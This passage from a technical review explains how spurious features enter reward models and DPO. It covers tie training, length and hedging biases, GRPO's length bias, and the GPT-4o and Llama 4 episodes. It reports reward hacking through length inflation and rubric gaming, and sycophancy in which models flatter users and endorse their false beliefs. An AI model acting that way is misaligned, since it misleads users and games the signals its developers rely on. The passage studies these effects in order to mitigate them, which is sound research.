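| Gaussian differences | The researchers set the average difference between winners and losers directly | The chosen averages imply a judge who responds to spurious features |
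| Linear model with a causal-only judge | A Bradley–Terry judge weighs only causal features | It should vanish with enough data and training |
| Neural network | A hidden quality score drives the labels and both groups of features | Spurious features add information about quality |
| Linear reward model on five items | The spurious feature always changes together with one causal feature | Ordinary pairs cannot separate the two |
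| Hotel recommendations | A utility score sets both the label and the spurious attributes | The attributes summarise the utility |

The Gaussian case implicitly includes a judge. If winner-minus-loser differences follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, Bayes' rule shows that the labels are exactly those of a Bradley–Terry judge with weights $2C^{-1}\mu$. Choosing $\mu$ and $C$ freely therefore amounts to choosing a judge, and nearly every choice gives one with nonzero weight on the spurious features.

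In the most informative simulation, which used a causal-only judge, the spurious weights rose above the predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for the linear approximation. The cancellation would also produce a rise followed by a fall if the spurious weights were on their way to zero.

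One other linear simulation used labels that depend only on causal features, but its results seem to support the cancellation less. Accuracy stayed just below chance on test data where the spurious features had changed sign. The simulation capped the overall size of the learned weights at 1, which shifts some weight onto correlated features if the judge's weights are larger than 1. The listed settings do not include the judge's weights, so it is unclear how much the cap contributed to the low accuracy.

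Spurious features are still a realistic concern, because real judges have tastes in style and real learners have imperfect information about quality. These two causes need different fixes. A better judge is enough if the weight on length comes from the judge's taste, but a learner that uses length to make up for missing information about quality will keep doing so even with a perfect judge.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

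A weight on a spurious feature does no harm while the correlation behind it lasts. The damage comes when the correlation changes between training (distribution $P$) and use (distribution $Q$). If the causal features keep the same averages, the change in the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct label is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_s^{\top}\big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big).$$

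For a model with a positive weight on length, this is negative if good answers have a smaller length advantage in use than in training. It is most negative when the better answers are shorter.

Moya and colleagues split the total shortfall in use into two parts. Writing $J_Q$ for the average log-probability under $Q$, $\theta_Q$ for the best possible weights there, $\theta_P$ for the weights that unlimited training data would produce, and $\hat\theta$ for the weights actually learned,

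$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \big[J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_P)\big] + \big[J_Q(\theta_P) - J_Q(\hat\theta)\big].$$

The second bracket is estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, while the first does not depend on the dataset's size. More pairs from the same source bring $\hat\theta$ closer to $\theta_P$, so if $\theta_P$ includes a weight on length, they only make the estimate of that weight more precise.

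In the neural network simulation, the network was about 25% accurate on pairs whose spurious features pointed to the worse option, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

If the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model that uses only the causal features, and the learner observes all of those features, the weight on length at $\theta_P$ is zero. Any weight on length learned from a finite dataset is then estimation error, and more data of the same kind removes it.

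### Hotels and ties

Moya and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on 5,000 invented choices between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, including street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect which hotel was better, but in the training data the better hotel nearly always had more impressive values for them.

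The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when this pattern held. Accuracy fell to 74% when the seven attributes no longer tracked quality and to 64% when the better hotels had the less impressive values. The 74% figure may be slightly off, because the separate accuracies for the two hotel positions are 74.5% and 77.8%, which can't average to 74%.

The proposed remedy is tie training. A tie is a pair of responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features. The researchers choose each winner at random and add the labeled ties to the ordinary training data, without changing the loss function.

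Random labels on ties are useful because the loss is higher on average when the model scores one response above the other. Suppose it scores the longer response two points higher. The loss is about 0.13 if the random label matches this ranking and 2.13 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.13. If the model scored both responses equally, the loss would be about 0.69 with either label. Training can lower the loss on ties only by closing the gap in scores, and since the causal features are the same in both responses, it has to do so by reducing the weights on the features that differ.

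In the equations, ties add nothing to $\mu$, because the random labels average out, but they do add to the spurious part of $\Sigma$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, $\lambda_0$ the variation of the spurious features in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ their variation in ties. If that variation is equal in all directions, the spurious weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

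of their former size. With 30% ties and five times as much variation in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, that is about a third. The proof needs a further technical condition, which rules out sets of ties that would strengthen the pull of the spurious features by altering how they interact with the causal ones.

If the judge is sound and the spurious weight is already zero, the model gives both responses in an exact tie the same score, so the tie doesn't change the solution.

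When ties made up 30% of the hotel data, accuracy was 92% under the original pattern, 83% without it and 87% with it reversed. The reversed test was easier than the one without a pattern, possibly because a small leftover weight does limited harm when the attributes are consistently reversed. It mostly narrows the better hotel's lead, while unrelated attributes add noise that can tip close decisions either way.

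In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, about half of the gain from making them 50%. Accuracy on that test also depended on the kind of tie. It was 77% when the ties' spurious attributes followed the small remaining difference in utility, and 87% when those attributes contrasted as much as possible. Both sets contained the same number of ties, so extra data alone cannot explain the ten-point difference.

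### Objections to tie training

Tie training edits the dataset to weaken the correlation, so one would expect it to work, but it requires relatively little of the developer. Nobody has to decide which response is better, or even know which spurious features the model has picked up, as long as the ties vary in those features.

Finding the ties is a more serious difficulty. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true quality is hidden and that equality is hard to verify, though near-ties also worked in their tests. A biased judge will also be biased about which pairs are equal. For example, a judge who likes length will see a tie between a good short answer and a slightly worse long one. Training on that pair teaches the model to accept the same loss of quality for added length that the judge accepts.

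Suppose quick judgments have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality and careful ones 0.95. Training on ties chosen by careful judgment can weaken the model's reliance on features that sway only quick judgments, but it can't correct mistakes common to both. It is therefore better suited to fixing a model that relies on the wrong features despite adequate labels than to correcting for labels that reward the wrong thing.

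Someone who can find near-equal pairs could label the slightly better response as the winner instead of labeling at random. This would keep a little information about quality, but style is most likely to sway the judge when the responses are close, and random labels avoid that risk. Another option is to build pairs in which the better response has less of the unwanted feature. These pairs lower the feature's weight more strongly than ties do, but they work only for features someone has identified, and they can make the weight negative, so that the model penalizes the feature. This probably happened to the reward model that Zhou and colleagues trained against biased wrong answers. Ties don't tend to overshoot in this way because the loss on a tie is lowest when the weight is zero.

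### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are more useful than others. If a model already gives both responses the same score, training on the tie changes nothing. In October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues looked for ways to pick the most effective ties from a larger pool (*Selective Tie Learning*).

Moya and colleagues' more precise method estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's sensitivity to spurious features. For a log-linear policy, this depends on the size of the score gap on the tie and on whether the resulting update, once the other weights have adjusted, opposes the model's current reliance on those features. Some ties would increase that reliance. Because estimating the curvature of the loss takes a lot of computation, they also propose a simpler method, which scores every candidate tie with the existing model and keeps those with the largest gaps. They prove that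 this is the best rule on average among those that use only the gaps, if the spurious differences follow a particular Gaussian pattern.

They tried both methods on a new version of the hotel task and on an emoji task. For the emoji task, they took pairs of one safe and one unsafe response from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, always labelled the safe one as the winner, and inserted small blue diamonds into the text. The safe response usually had more diamonds than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the reversed test. Each tie paired the safe response with diamonds and the same response without them.

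Choosing 500 ties by score gap from a pool of 2,000 gave 92.1% accuracy on the reversed hotel test, compared with 74.6% for choosing them at random. On emojis the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. Choosing by score gap did about as well as the more resource-intensive method on hotels and better on emojis. Its advantage over random choice narrowed as the selection approached the whole pool, because the two methods then chose mostly the same ties.

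These tasks also avoid the cancellation, because the number of diamonds depends directly on which response wins. In the accompanying linear simulations, a hidden utility determines the labels, and the learner observes that utility only through noisy causal and spurious features. This explains why the models rely on features that no judge rewarded.

On the emoji task, the correction with all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy under the original pattern from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model stopped using a cue that had been helping it. The researchers also tried training an existing model further with ties instead of training again from the start. With 100 ties, continued training scored higher on the reversed hotel test (67.3% against 55.9%), but with all 2,000 it scored lower (80.2% against 95.3%). Continued training raised accuracy on the reversed tests, yet the resulting models separated responses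 that differed only in spurious features more strongly than before, so higher accuracy on such a test does not prove that a model has stopped using the feature.

### Biases in recent reward models

The theory treats a bias as a weight on a single feature. Fein and colleagues tested how well this describes five reward models, four recent and one from 2023 based on the older DeBERTa architecture. They looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that represents the bias, by taking the average activation for examples with the feature and subtracting the average for examples without it. They then removed that direction before the model computed its score. If the bias largely disappears, a single direction describes it well enough.

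To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems and compared how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was verbose (477 words). All five models showed a length bias, but its direction varied. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but favoured the correct answer when it was verbose. Several of the newer models penalised verbose answers so much that they preferred a shorter wrong answer to a longer correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards longer answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can introduce the opposite bias.

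The bias against uncertainty was more uniform. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with this hedge, although the hedged version is less misleading.

Removing one direction significantly reduced both biases. After the correction for uncertainty, each model preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the options correctly and hedged answers where it had not, which is roughly what a user would want. The method also reduced a bias related to answer order.

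Sycophancy and a bias first described by Fein and colleagues both resisted this treatment. In the latter, reward models favour or penalise text according to how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these two biases depend on context and are hard to separate from signs of real quality, so removing one direction may shift the bias instead of eliminating it. The idea of a single spurious weight therefore fits length and hedging better than sycophancy.

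## What reinforcement learning on a reward model does to responses

A reward model with a small weight on length does little harm when it only ranks existing responses, because the weight changes only a few close comparisons. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write responses that score highly under the same model, so the same small weight can change the typical response. In a simple case, the solution of the KL-penalised objective gives the exact size of this change.

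### From a small weight to a large shift

Suppose that the lengths $L$ of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and that length is independent of quality $q$. The reward is $r = q + bL$, where $b$ is the reward for each extra token (a word or part of a word). The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{q/\beta}e^{bL/\beta}$. Because quality and length are independent, the first factor doesn't affect the distribution of lengths, which becomes

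$$p^{*}(L) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(L-m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{bL}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(L-m-bs^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}\Big).$$

This is a normal distribution with the same variance and a higher mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[L] = m + \frac{b\,s^2}{\beta}.$$

The KL penalty limits the drift because it grows faster than the reward. Lengthening responses by $\delta$ tokens on average adds $b\delta$ to the reward and $\beta\delta^2/(2s^2)$ to the penalty, so the reward minus the penalty is largest at $\delta = bs^2/\beta$.

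For example, suppose the reference responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, and judges have a very slight preference for longer responses. Of two equally good responses, they choose the one that is 60 tokens longer 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1, so $b = 0.1/60$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the mean length rises by $(0.1/60) \times 3{,}600/0.1 = 60$ tokens. With $\beta = 0.04$, it rises by 150 tokens to 350, a length that fewer than 1 in 100 of the reference responses reach. Yet the judges would choose a 350-token response over an equally good 200-token one only about 56% of the time.

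The variance in length affects the drift as much as the weight does. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the drift, while a reference policy that always wrote 200 tokens would not drift because its lengths would not vary. Real lengths also tend to have a long upper tail, which makes the drift larger. If lengths follow a lognormal distribution, a common model of skewed quantities, no finite optimum exists, and responses would grow until they hit the token limit or the reward stopped rising with length.

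Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that does not need the normal distribution. For any bounded property $g$ of a response, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g,\,r)}{\beta},$$

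where the approximation holds for large $\beta$. A property becomes more common if it goes together with high reward among the responses the reference policy already writes.

If $g$ is length and $r = q + bL$, the covariance is $\mathrm{Cov}(L,q) + b\,s^2$. The first term is the growth in length that comes with better answers, and the second is the effect of the bias. Both make responses longer, so an increase in length after training does not by itself show that the reward is biased.

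### How much of the gain is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tries to measure how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer responses. Earlier researchers had noticed that responses grew longer but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO.

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. WebGPT contains questions that need long answers, with labels from people. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model wrote the winning and losing responses under different instructions, such as to be unhelpful.

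| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
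| Win rate of the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates are against the model before PPO. To calculate the share of the reward gain within length bins, the researchers sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards inside each bin. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained within bins, whereas most of it would have if PPO had improved responses at every length.

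The lengths before and after training barely overlapped on WebGPT and Stack, so few responses shared a bin. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may be relatively high because its responses were close to the length limit from the start and had little room to grow. The remaining gain came from longer responses, but these could also have been more informative, so the analysis does not show how much of the reward was undeserved.

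In the second experiment, the researchers discarded the reward model and used

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{length}(y)}{T} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when a response has the target length $T$, set at 156, 250 and 120 tokens for the three settings. This reward contains no information about quality, yet the resulting models won about as often as those trained on the learned reward.

The judges were simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour length. But the judges did not always prefer longer text. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the original model averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%, while responses from a model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, training for length produced responses averaging 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest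 that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its responses with more description. A reward for length alone may therefore have improved the content too, and the win rate does not separate that effect from the effect of what the reward model learned from preferences.

### Countermeasures that failed

A stronger KL penalty reduces both growth in length and improvement in quality. If quality is also normally distributed, with variance $s_q^2$, it rises by $s_q^2/\beta$, so the ratio of the two changes does not depend on $\beta$.

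In the experiments, tripling $\beta$ lowered the win rate against standard PPO to between 43% and 45%. By the drift formula, it should also have cut length growth to a third. Growth fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT, but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and it rose from 35 to 38 on RLCD. Real training runs may stop short of the optimum, and response lengths are neither normally distributed nor unlimited, so the formula explains the direction of the drift better than its size.

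Singhal and colleagues tried three other changes to PPO. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened responses on RLCD but stopped the reward from improving on WebGPT and Stack. Leaving long responses out of the updates worked only on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards trained successfully in all three settings and nearly halved the length on WebGPT with little loss in win rate, but its responses clearly lost to those from standard PPO on Stack and RLCD. In every run that trained successfully, responses were still longer than before PPO and earned less reward than under standard PPO.

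Changing the reward model had larger but less consistent effects. The researchers balanced the preference pairs so that winners were longer than losers as often as they were shorter, and by similar margins. On Stack, this shortened responses from the original 203 tokens to 148, and the shorter responses beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right on only 52.6% of pairs, little better than chance. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation between length and reward, from 0.67 to 0.62.

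The researchers also added pairs in which a losing response to the right prompt beat a winning response to some other prompt, to teach the reward model about relevance. On WebGPT, this cut the reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy. PPO still lengthened the responses to 139 tokens.

The high correlation is odd because the longer response won only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's score gap on each training pair and found that most gaps stayed close to zero. On pairs with a large gap, the model usually scored the longer response higher, including most of those it ranked incorrectly. Length therefore seems to have been one of the few patterns the reward model learned well, and it influenced the scores more than the labels.

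### Tastes that the preference data do not contain

A reward can also favour a feature that hardly correlates with the labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a dialogue model with reinforcement learning on a reward for helpfulness. After training, about half of its responses contained a list. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained one.

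The covariance result implies that a small reward bonus can produce such a change. If lists receive a fixed bonus $c$ and are otherwise unrelated to the reward, the optimal policy multiplies their odds by $e^{c/\beta}$. Going from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5, which requires a bonus of 0.24 when $\beta = 0.1$. A judge with that preference would choose a list over an otherwise equal response 56% of the time.

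But the shares are equal among winning and losing responses, which gives no sign of even this mild preference. Eisenstein and colleagues think the explanation is extrapolation, because the reward models had to score responses unlike those that judges had compared.

Their other experiments fit this account. In summarising Reddit posts, the trained policy wrote summaries twice as long as before training and copied longer sequences from the post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward measured whether a news summary was consistent with its source, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances of error. Whether reinforcement learning lengthens or shortens text depends on the reward.

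Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether several reward models could correct one another's errors. They pretrained five versions of a language model, differing only in random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. But given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different responses highest more than half the time.

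Combining the scores of five reward models with different pretraining raised the win rate against the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model. Summaries picked from a set by one of the largest of the five models won 85.3% of the time on average, while those picked by the combined score won 90% of the time. But the combined score produced just as many lists and equally long summaries, because the models shared those biases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically, showing that averaging reward models cancels their independent errors but leaves the shared ones.

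### Newer models and other kinds of reward

The models in these two experiments are now old, but newer models' responses also get longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on a reward model doubled its average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training with rewards rescaled to discourage needless length gave an average of 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8.

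In 2023, most attempts to control length lowered either reward or win rate, but large gains no longer seem to require longer responses. During the rescaled run, responses first grew and then shrank, so the extra length may have helped the policy find better answers that it could later give in fewer words.

Responses can also grow longer without a reward model trained on preference pairs. Some developers instead score responses against a rubric, a list of things that a good response should contain or avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during such training. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that required certain content, but length had almost no relation to whether responses satisfied the items that prohibited content. Longer responses also made more claims that could be wrong. The evidence is correlational,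 but it suggests that a rubric made up mostly of things to include rewards length even if no item mentions it.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that responses grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal tasks and 2,400 on financial tasks to about 4,900 on both, regardless of which model scored them. These runs had no effective KL penalty, and the measurements don't distinguish useful elaboration from padding.

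Some runs shorten responses instead. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded only for its final answer stopped writing out its reasoning, and its responses shrank almost to nothing. A reward that also covered the reasoning steps made responses grow without limit unless the researchers added a length penalty.

### Length bias in the algorithm

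An optimisation algorithm can also cause drift by favouring certain lengths, even when the reward ignores length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such a bias in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero.

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to each question and compares each response's reward $R_i$ with the group's average. Leaving aside a safeguard that limits the size of each step, it changes the policy in the direction

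$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}), \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of response $y_i$, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which is positive for better-than-average responses and negative for worse ones.

The bias comes from dividing by the response length $|y_i|$. If two wrong answers of 100 and 400 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.0025 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the short wrong answer more strongly per token. Among correct answers, it encourages the short ones more. As a result, the policy learns to give shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

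Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by response length and by the standard deviation. They compared the two algorithms on school competition mathematics with a small Qwen model. The reward was one for a correct final answer and zero otherwise, and they used no KL penalty. Responses grew under both algorithms as the reward rose, but they kept growing after the reward began to level off only under GRPO. Wrong answers became much shorter under Dr. GRPO.

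These results suggest that some, but not all, of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers came from the algorithm. Many researchers had read that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The comparison also changed a second thing, the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence that wrong answers play a role. It found that a simpler training method produced longer responses when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

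Later measurements point to a smaller effect, at least early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to primary school mathematics problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of right and wrong answers largely balance within a single step of GRPO, and that the bias is stronger in a related algorithm called GSPO. The bias tends to shorten responses when a model is mostly right and lengthen them when it is mostly wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, presents Dr. GRPO as one of the standard fixes.

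The discovery also complicates the older results. Liu and colleagues examined five public implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by response length, although the published algorithm doesn't. One of the five was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used, so this division may have contributed to the growth in length they measured. It probably wasn't the main cause on Stack, where training with the same software made responses shorter than the original ones after the researchers balanced the preference data.

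### When optimisation makes a model more sycophantic

Choosing the best of several responses doesn't update the policy, so it avoids the problem of a biased algorithm. Any change must come from the reward and the available responses. Shapira and colleagues used this method to study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief the user has expressed.

One experiment used factual questions that included a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The average score was higher for the endorsements on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts and higher for the corrections on the rest.

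Shapira and colleagues then sampled several responses to each of the same prompts from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on prompts where the reward favoured correction. The model was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before, as one would expect if the first group of prompts had the larger effect. This comparison is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because PPO changes the model in many other ways.

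The average reward gap reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to flatter or correct the user. Every correction scores 1, while flattering responses score 0 in 95% of cases and 2 in the other 5%. Flattery averages only 0.1, and with $\beta = 1$ its share falls from 50% to about 33%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the few high-scoring flattering responses gain enough probability to raise flattery's share to about 73%. A developer who tested a mildly optimised model could conclude that training reduces flattery and then find the opposite after optimising harder.

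Shapira and colleagues attribute the reward gap to the judges' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward is higher for agreement than for correction exactly when the average log-odds of agreement beating correction are positive. Judges can prefer the agreeing response in most pairs without giving it a higher average reward, if they strongly prefer the correction in a few others. They suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may believe the mistake in it, but they haven't tested this.

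They also derive the smallest change to the optimal policy that would stop agreement from increasing, which amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. In the example with $\beta = 0.25$, a penalty of about 0.25 would bring flattery back to 50%. The derivation assumes a developer can reliably detect agreement with a false belief, but any real detector makes mistakes, and the policy could learn to exploit them.

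### Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o

Two releases in April 2025 brought these biases to public attention, but neither was a controlled experiment. Meta announced its Llama 4 models with an Arena score of 1417, which put Llama 4 Maverick in second place. Willison pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta released.

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons with other models. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it described the variant as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the variant's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The variant fell to fifth place when Arena adjusted for style, and the released version later entered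 the ranking in 32nd place.

The case shows that a model customised to please voters used features that voters are known to like, but not which part of the training produced them. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of what Meta has made public, lists light supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and light DPO for the Llama 4 family, and any of these could have changed the style. The drop from second to fifth place also can't be compared directly with the drop to 32nd. The first came from a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, while the second came from comparing two different models, which may also have differed in tone or substance. Score differences between neighbouring models were often tiny, so a small change in score could mean a large change in rank.

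On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

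OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This explanation fits the covariance result. If the total reward is a weighted sum $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, then under weak optimisation the change in agreement is approximately

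$$\frac{w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the primary reward $r_1$ discourages agreement and user feedback $r_2$ mildly encourages it. Adding the feedback or lowering the weight of the primary reward can switch the combined reward from discouraging agreement to encouraging it, even if each reward is useful on its own.

But OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that removed the changes one at a time. Users also rated single responses, so the case is not direct evidence about preference pairs. It does show that user approval can fail to expose the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

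## Why direct preference optimisation lengthens responses

DPO can make answers much longer even though it trains only on stored responses, which would seem to give a policy little opportunity to exploit a flawed reward. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small Pythia model on two public datasets in which preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The averages were 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in the HH-RLHF dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

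Lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers with DPO, as they do in reinforcement learning. But DPO's loss also depends on length in a way that the single score from a separate reward model does not.

### Adding up tokens

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so DPO's implicit reward for a response of $T$ tokens, leaving out the term that depends only on the prompt, is

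$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO's implicit reward favours longer responses because it sums per-token log-probability ratios between the policy and the reference model. For example, if each token contributes 0.02 in a 100-token response and 0.015 in a 200-token response, the totals before multiplying by $\beta$ are 2 and 3. The longer response therefore gets the higher reward, although its average per token is lower.

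The sum is not a mistake. DPO's derivation requires it, and a policy flexible enough to fit every preference would recover the judge's scores at any length. The difficulty is that training can lower the loss by an easier route. Suppose it finds a change that adds the same small amount $\varepsilon$ to every token's log ratio, in winners and losers alike. The reward gap is then $\beta\varepsilon(T_w - T_l)$, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the winner and the loser, and the first update moves $\varepsilon$ in the direction of

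$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[T_w - T_l].$$

Raising $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss if winners are longer on average, but it teaches the policy nothing about quality. If winners and losers have the same average length, the loss favours neither raising nor lowering $\varepsilon$. The sum can therefore lengthen responses in this way only when the labels contain a length gap.

Very small changes in per-token probabilities can alter the length of a response. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, so its responses average 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length but raises the log-probability of continuing by only about 0.005 per token. If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, this change raises its log-probability by about 0.5 more than the rejected one's, before multiplying by $\beta$.

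Lu and colleagues also argue, only partly correctly, that pairs with longer winners dominate the updates because those winners' rewards are too high. A larger reward gap reduces a pair's weight in the DPO update, which works against this effect. But each update sums contributions from all the tokens, and a longer winner has more tokens to make more likely.

### Penalising length or sampling tokens

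Park and colleagues started from the usual KL-penalised objective and subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Repeating DPO's derivation with this reward gives the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)\right].$$

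The new terms reduce the initial weight on pairs with longer winners, although they look like a bonus for length. They account for part of a longer response's win, which leaves less for the policy to fit. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts training with a weight of 0.27 if the winner is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter, compared with 0.5 without the new terms.

GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the winning answers in the data. At the same $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. It had a clearer advantage over raising $\beta$. Models with a low $\beta$ and a length penalty wrote answers about as long as those from models with $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and close to 15% higher on TL;DR.

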